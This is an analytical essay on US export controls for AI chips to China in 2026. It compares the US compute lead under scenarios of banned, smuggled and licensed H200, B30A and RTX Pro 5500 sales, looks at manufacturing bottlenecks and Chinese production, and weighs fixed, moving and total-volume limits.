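The second calculation assumes that manufacturers make extra chips for China. If they can't, Chinese orders reduce everyone else's supply and the lead falls to 3.3. The table gives the full range, with China's imports calculated from IFP's assumptions.

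| Scenario for 2026 | China's imports (B300-equivalents) | US lead if supply can grow | US lead if it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, no smuggling | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| Ban, 4% of US chips smuggled | 276,000 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.13 million | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.95 million | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| China buys 45% of all US companies' planned output | 3.1 million | 1.6 | China leads by 1.1 |

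The fall from 31 to 4 exaggerates what a change of policy would do, because it compares sales with a ban that nobody evades, and smuggling is substantial. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. An H200 server uses about 1.3 kW per chip, so that is enough power for nearly 1.2 million H200s, or 310,000 B300-equivalents. This stock probably built up over several years.

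Some of their evidence is public. China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports shipping to China, because many servers travel through other countries. Those that pass through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, a price that fits almost nothing but AI servers. The trade category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to export, so the gap doesn't directly measure smuggled chips. Still, a ban with some smuggling is the more realistic comparison, and relative to such a ban, B30A sales would cut the lead from 11 or 12 to between 3 and 4.

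The lead of 31 under a perfect ban depends heavily on the estimate of China's own production, but the lead of about four with B30A sales depends on it very little. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) puts a million H200s at about four times what China could make in 2026, which implies Chinese production of only 66,000 B300-equivalents. With this figure, the October model gives a lead of 78 under a perfect ban and 4.3 with B30A sales. If Chinese production were instead double IFP's estimate of 167,000, the two leads would be 15 and 3.5.

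TPP also overstates the lead of Nvidia's newest chips, because it rates the B300 on 4-bit arithmetic and Huawei's 910C on 16-bit. The 910C has 20% of the B300's TPP but 30% of its 16-bit performance.

These ratios cover only the chips added in one year. IFP put the existing US lead in AI supercomputers at about fivefold in 2025. A well-enforced ban would have widened that lead, but B30A sales at the 26 per cent level would have narrowed it, because the United States would have added only 3.3 to 4 times as much as China.

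The model leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Overseas data centres supply about 30 per cent of the AI computing available to Chinese firms, according to *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). IFP had projected that this rented computing would equal a million H100s by the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. A million H100s are equivalent to about 263,000 B300s, more than IFP expected China to manufacture in all of 2026. The rule of 19 November now requires licences for large-scale renting. Tencent has said this could delay its next generation of models, and Alibaba has said it could scale back its data centre plans.

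### Does a simpler package spare scarce capacity?

Selling to China can also shrink the American lead by using up manufacturing capacity. A chip needs processor wafers, memory and packaging, and a shortage of any one of them limits output. Simpler packaging relieves only some of these shortages.

| | RTX Pro 5500 | B30A | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor silicon | About 750 mm² | About 800 mm² | 814 mm² | About 1,600 mm² |
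| Memory | GDDR7 | 4 HBM3E stacks, 12 dies high | 6 HBM3E stacks, 8 dies high | 8 HBM3E stacks, 8 dies high |
| Packaging | Ordinary substrate | CoWoS-S | CoWoS-S | CoWoS-L |

The H200 competes most directly for memory, since it uses the same HBM3E stacks as the B200. If suppliers can't make any more of them, each H200 costs 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 of a B200. IFP compares the two at 8-bit precision:

- Lost to US customers: 0.75 × 4,500 = 3,375 trillion operations per second
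- Gained by China: 1,979 trillion operations per second

The United States would lose at most 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. This limit assumes that the supply of HBM3E can't grow at all.

The same method gives a better result for the B30A. It uses exactly half as much memory as a B300 and has half its arithmetic speed, so US customers would lose only as much as China gained. Its CoWoS-S packaging might also help a little, because it uses a different interposer from the CoWoS-L in full Blackwell chips and wouldn't take up the lines that make CoWoS-L's silicon bridges. But the two types of packaging share equipment for attaching dies and substrates, and TSMC has been converting CoWoS-S capacity to CoWoS-L. Google's TPU v7 and AMD's MI355X also use CoWoS-S, so producing B30As could delay those chips instead of Nvidia's.

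The RTX Pro 5500 needs no HBM and no CoWoS. If either of those limits the output of accelerators, selling the card to China takes no computing power from US data centres. If wafers are the limit, it is the worst of the three. Its die takes about as much silicon as one of the B200's two dies. Each B200 die has a TPP of 18,000 to 20,000, but Nvidia must keep the card below 4,800 to avoid needing a licence, so US customers would lose about four times as much computing power as China gained.

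Evidence from 2026 points to shortages of all three inputs. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand for its 3-nanometre wafers was three times what it could supply. Hopper and Blackwell chips use an older family of processes, but the two families share 85 to 90 per cent of their tools, so continuing to make the older chips can delay TSMC's conversion of the older lines. Using graphics memory would not avoid the memory shortage. IFP cites reports that Nvidia would cut production of some gaming cards by 30 to 40 per cent to free memory for AI chips.

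For the H200, it matters whether Nvidia sells existing stock or makes new chips. IFP found only weak evidence that selling existing stock would hurt American buyers. Combined sales of the H100 and H200 fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, and Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s left over. It offered them to Chinese customers at around $27,000 each. Online prices in the United States were $30,000 to $34,000, though some large buyers could get them for as little as $17,000. A US company might have wanted the chips at the Chinese price, but checking that would require Nvidia's private order books.

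In contrast, new production could have displaced other chips. Nvidia made about 250,000 more H200s by early March 2026, which could have displaced up to 187,500 B200s. It then paused production while it waited for Chinese import approval, and reportedly moved the capacity to Vera Rubin, its next generation of chips. That is good evidence that US customers would otherwise have benefited from the capacity used for H200s. Packaging mattered less here because Amkor, a US packaging company with access to TSMC's technology, was reportedly doing most of it, but the chips still needed TSMC's wafers and scarce HBM.

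BIS's January policy requires exporters to certify that sales to China won't divert manufacturing capacity, but it gives no method for determining whether they will. IFP suggests asking TSMC and the memory makers directly, since an exporter can't know what those companies would otherwise have done with the capacity.

### What China can make for itself

Refusing to sell a chip achieves little if Chinese companies can make an equivalent in large numbers. Individually, their chips are not far behind the US products in question. Huawei's Ascend 950DT matches the B30A's memory bandwidth, and even the older 910C beats the RTX Pro 5500 on arithmetic speed and bandwidth.

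Quantity is the problem. IFP estimated that the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity for advanced processor wafers in 2025, after adjusting for quality. Reportedly, only 5 to 20 per cent of Huawei dies are usable. If the usable share is 12.5 per cent for China and 60 per cent for Nvidia's manufacturers, the gap grows to between 170 and 180 times.

IFP forecast a 70-fold "American" advantage in HBM for 2026. That figure counts all HBM made outside China, most of which comes from South Korea. On the Chinese side, it counts only the memory maker CXMT and leaves out Huawei's own HBM. The real gap is probably smaller, but there are still signs of a chip shortage in China. Kok and colleagues report that the foundry SMIC is running at 98 per cent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips.

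Packaging is a less secure point of control, partly because China already has some American packaging technology. In 2016 AMD sold an 85 per cent stake in its two packaging plants, in Suzhou and in Penang, Malaysia, to Tongfu Microelectronics for about $371 million. A Chinese state fund supplied roughly three-quarters of the money. *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Wilcox, 2026) found that the sale included a permanent, royalty-free licence to AMD's packaging technology. The plants can use the technology for any customer, and would keep the licence if AMD sold its remaining stake.

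The licence is less valuable for AI chips than it sounds. It covers basic processes for mounting dies on substrates, which advanced packaging builds on, and it dates from seven years before AMD launched the MI300X, which TSMC packaged. Tongfu named Huawei's chip-design subsidiary as an important customer in a 2016 filing, but Wilcox found no public record of Tongfu using AMD's technology for anyone except AMD.

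US controls do little to constrain Tongfu. It is not among BIS's approved packaging firms, so advanced chips that pass through it need a licence, but no rule limits how it uses technology it already has. Sanctions on Tongfu would also hurt AMD, which bought $1.5 billion of services from its joint venture with Tongfu in the first nine months of 2025 and has no other supplier that could replace it.

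Huawei has already sold a package with two dies and eight HBM stacks, so its difficulty seems to be getting enough good dies and memory. This is why IFP wants tighter controls on HBM and on deep-ultraviolet immersion lithography machines. China can still buy some models of these machines that are good enough to make 7-nanometre processors and advanced HBM. A Chinese securities report from March 2026, which Wilcox cites, said packaging will set the upper limit on China's computing power, but that does not fit well with the evidence on HBM.

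The shortage also weakens the argument that Nvidia's sales hold Huawei back. Huawei doesn't lose revenue to Nvidia while it can sell every chip it makes. The argument would be stronger in a few years if Huawei could make more chips than it could otherwise sell, but IFP expects the Chinese government to guarantee demand for its chips anyway.

### Licences, import limits and the halt

The US government tried licensed sales in 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License Information* (2026) disclosed that companies had applied to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China. BIS approved 879,868 of them between December 2025 and May 2026. That is within the range of 817,000 to about a million that IFP had predicted from BIS's cap on volume.

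The United States approved more than 879,000 AI chips for China, but far fewer arrived. U.S. records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Nvidia's $2.4 billion of Hopper sales in the quarter to October would be about 89,000 H200s at $27,000 each. Reuters reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each received around 10,000 chips, while about 600,000 remained in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports.

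On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason, but the Chinese import limits are the most likely explanation, since buyers had US approval and the chips were already nearby.

China's government did more than the American government to determine how many H200s Chinese companies could use. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong equal about 158,000 B300s in computing power, nearly as much as IFP expected China to produce all year. By leaving them there, China gave up a lot of computing power, which suggests that its government cares more about self-reliance than supporters of the sales had assumed. It doesn't want Chinese developers to depend on Nvidia, and it can prevent that even when Washington approves the sales. IFP also partly misjudged this, expecting Chinese import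 restrictions to be short-lived or to narrow. A year later the H200 was still largely shut out, though officials seemed more open to the RTX Pro 5500.

Meanwhile, US policy on Blackwell was getting stricter. Earlier in November Trump had talked of allowing sales to China in two or three years, but by the end of the month he had ruled them out, according to Times of Oman's *Trump praises Nvidia CEO Huang, rules out China getting Blackwell chips* (2026). The two statements are compatible if he meant that China can't have the chips yet.

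Congress may make this decision itself. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. A senior House Republican released the defence bill's text, including three measures on chips, on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. The Chinese government had already objected in July, when Congress first moved to add the measures. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) called that move a new escalation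 in the two countries' technology rivalry.

The ban would presumably cover the B30A, because it is a Blackwell chip with twice the H200's TPP. A slowed-down card like the RTX Pro 5500 would probably fall outside the ban if the final law defines Blackwell-class chips by performance.

### Fixed limits, moving limits and limits on the total

A fixed threshold, such as a TPP of 4,800, is easy to check and gives companies time to plan, but it doesn't change as chips improve. American chips exceed it by more each year, which suits people who want the largest possible lead. Chinese chips can also overtake it. Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960DT in early 2027 with 9.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, well above BIS's January limit of 6.5 TB/s for case-by-case review. Once Huawei can make such chips in quantity, refusing to sell American chips with the same bandwidth will achieve little.

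Trump's remark about Blackwell describes a moving limit, under which China would get each generation once Nvidia had something better. This would keep some revenue coming in and give Chinese buyers a reason to wait for American chips, but it could soon allow exports of very powerful chips. When BIS opened the way for H200 exports in January, the B300 had 3.8 times the H200's TPP. Nvidia's Rubin R200, at 33,300 trillion 4-bit operations per second, has a TPP of about 133,000, which is 4.4 times the B30A's. A rule that kept the gap as wide as it was in January would allow the B30A as soon as Rubin became the standard for comparison. Chinese companies could then build clusters of any size from it, so the fixed ratio between chips would be a poor guide to the ratio of computing power between the two countries.

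Limits on total computing power deal with that problem directly. Suppose the United States wanted to receive ten times as much new computing power as China in a year like IFP's 2026. China's total could then be at most 5.17 million ÷ 10 = 517,000 B300-equivalents. Subtracting its own production of 167,000 leaves 350,000 for imports. The table converts this into numbers of chips, assuming the RTX Pro 5500 has the highest TPP it could have without a licence.

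| Chip | Imports allowed, no smuggling | Imports allowed if 4% of US chips are smuggled | Total memory bandwidth, no smuggling |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1.3 million | 280,000 | 6.4 million TB/s |
| B30A | 700,000 | 150,000 | 2.8 million TB/s |
| RTX Pro 5500 | 4.4 million | 930,000 | 6.1 million TB/s |

The type of package makes no difference to a limit like this, because each chip uses up part of the allowance. But the result depends heavily on smuggling, which officials can only estimate. Counting TPP alone also favours chips with high memory bandwidth relative to their arithmetic speed. H200s would bring in more than twice as much memory bandwidth as B30As with the same total TPP, so a good limit would count both TPP and bandwidth.

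BIS already has two partial limits on totals. One limits exports of a licensed chip relative to its US sales, without accounting for what China already has. The other applies to large-scale renting in data centres outside China. Neither covers the RTX Pro 5500 when Nvidia ships it directly to Chinese companies without a licence. If Nvidia sent them 3 million, China would gain up to 240,000 B300-equivalents, more than IFP expected it to make in 2026. To control the total, BIS would have to count cards that are individually too slow to need a licence.
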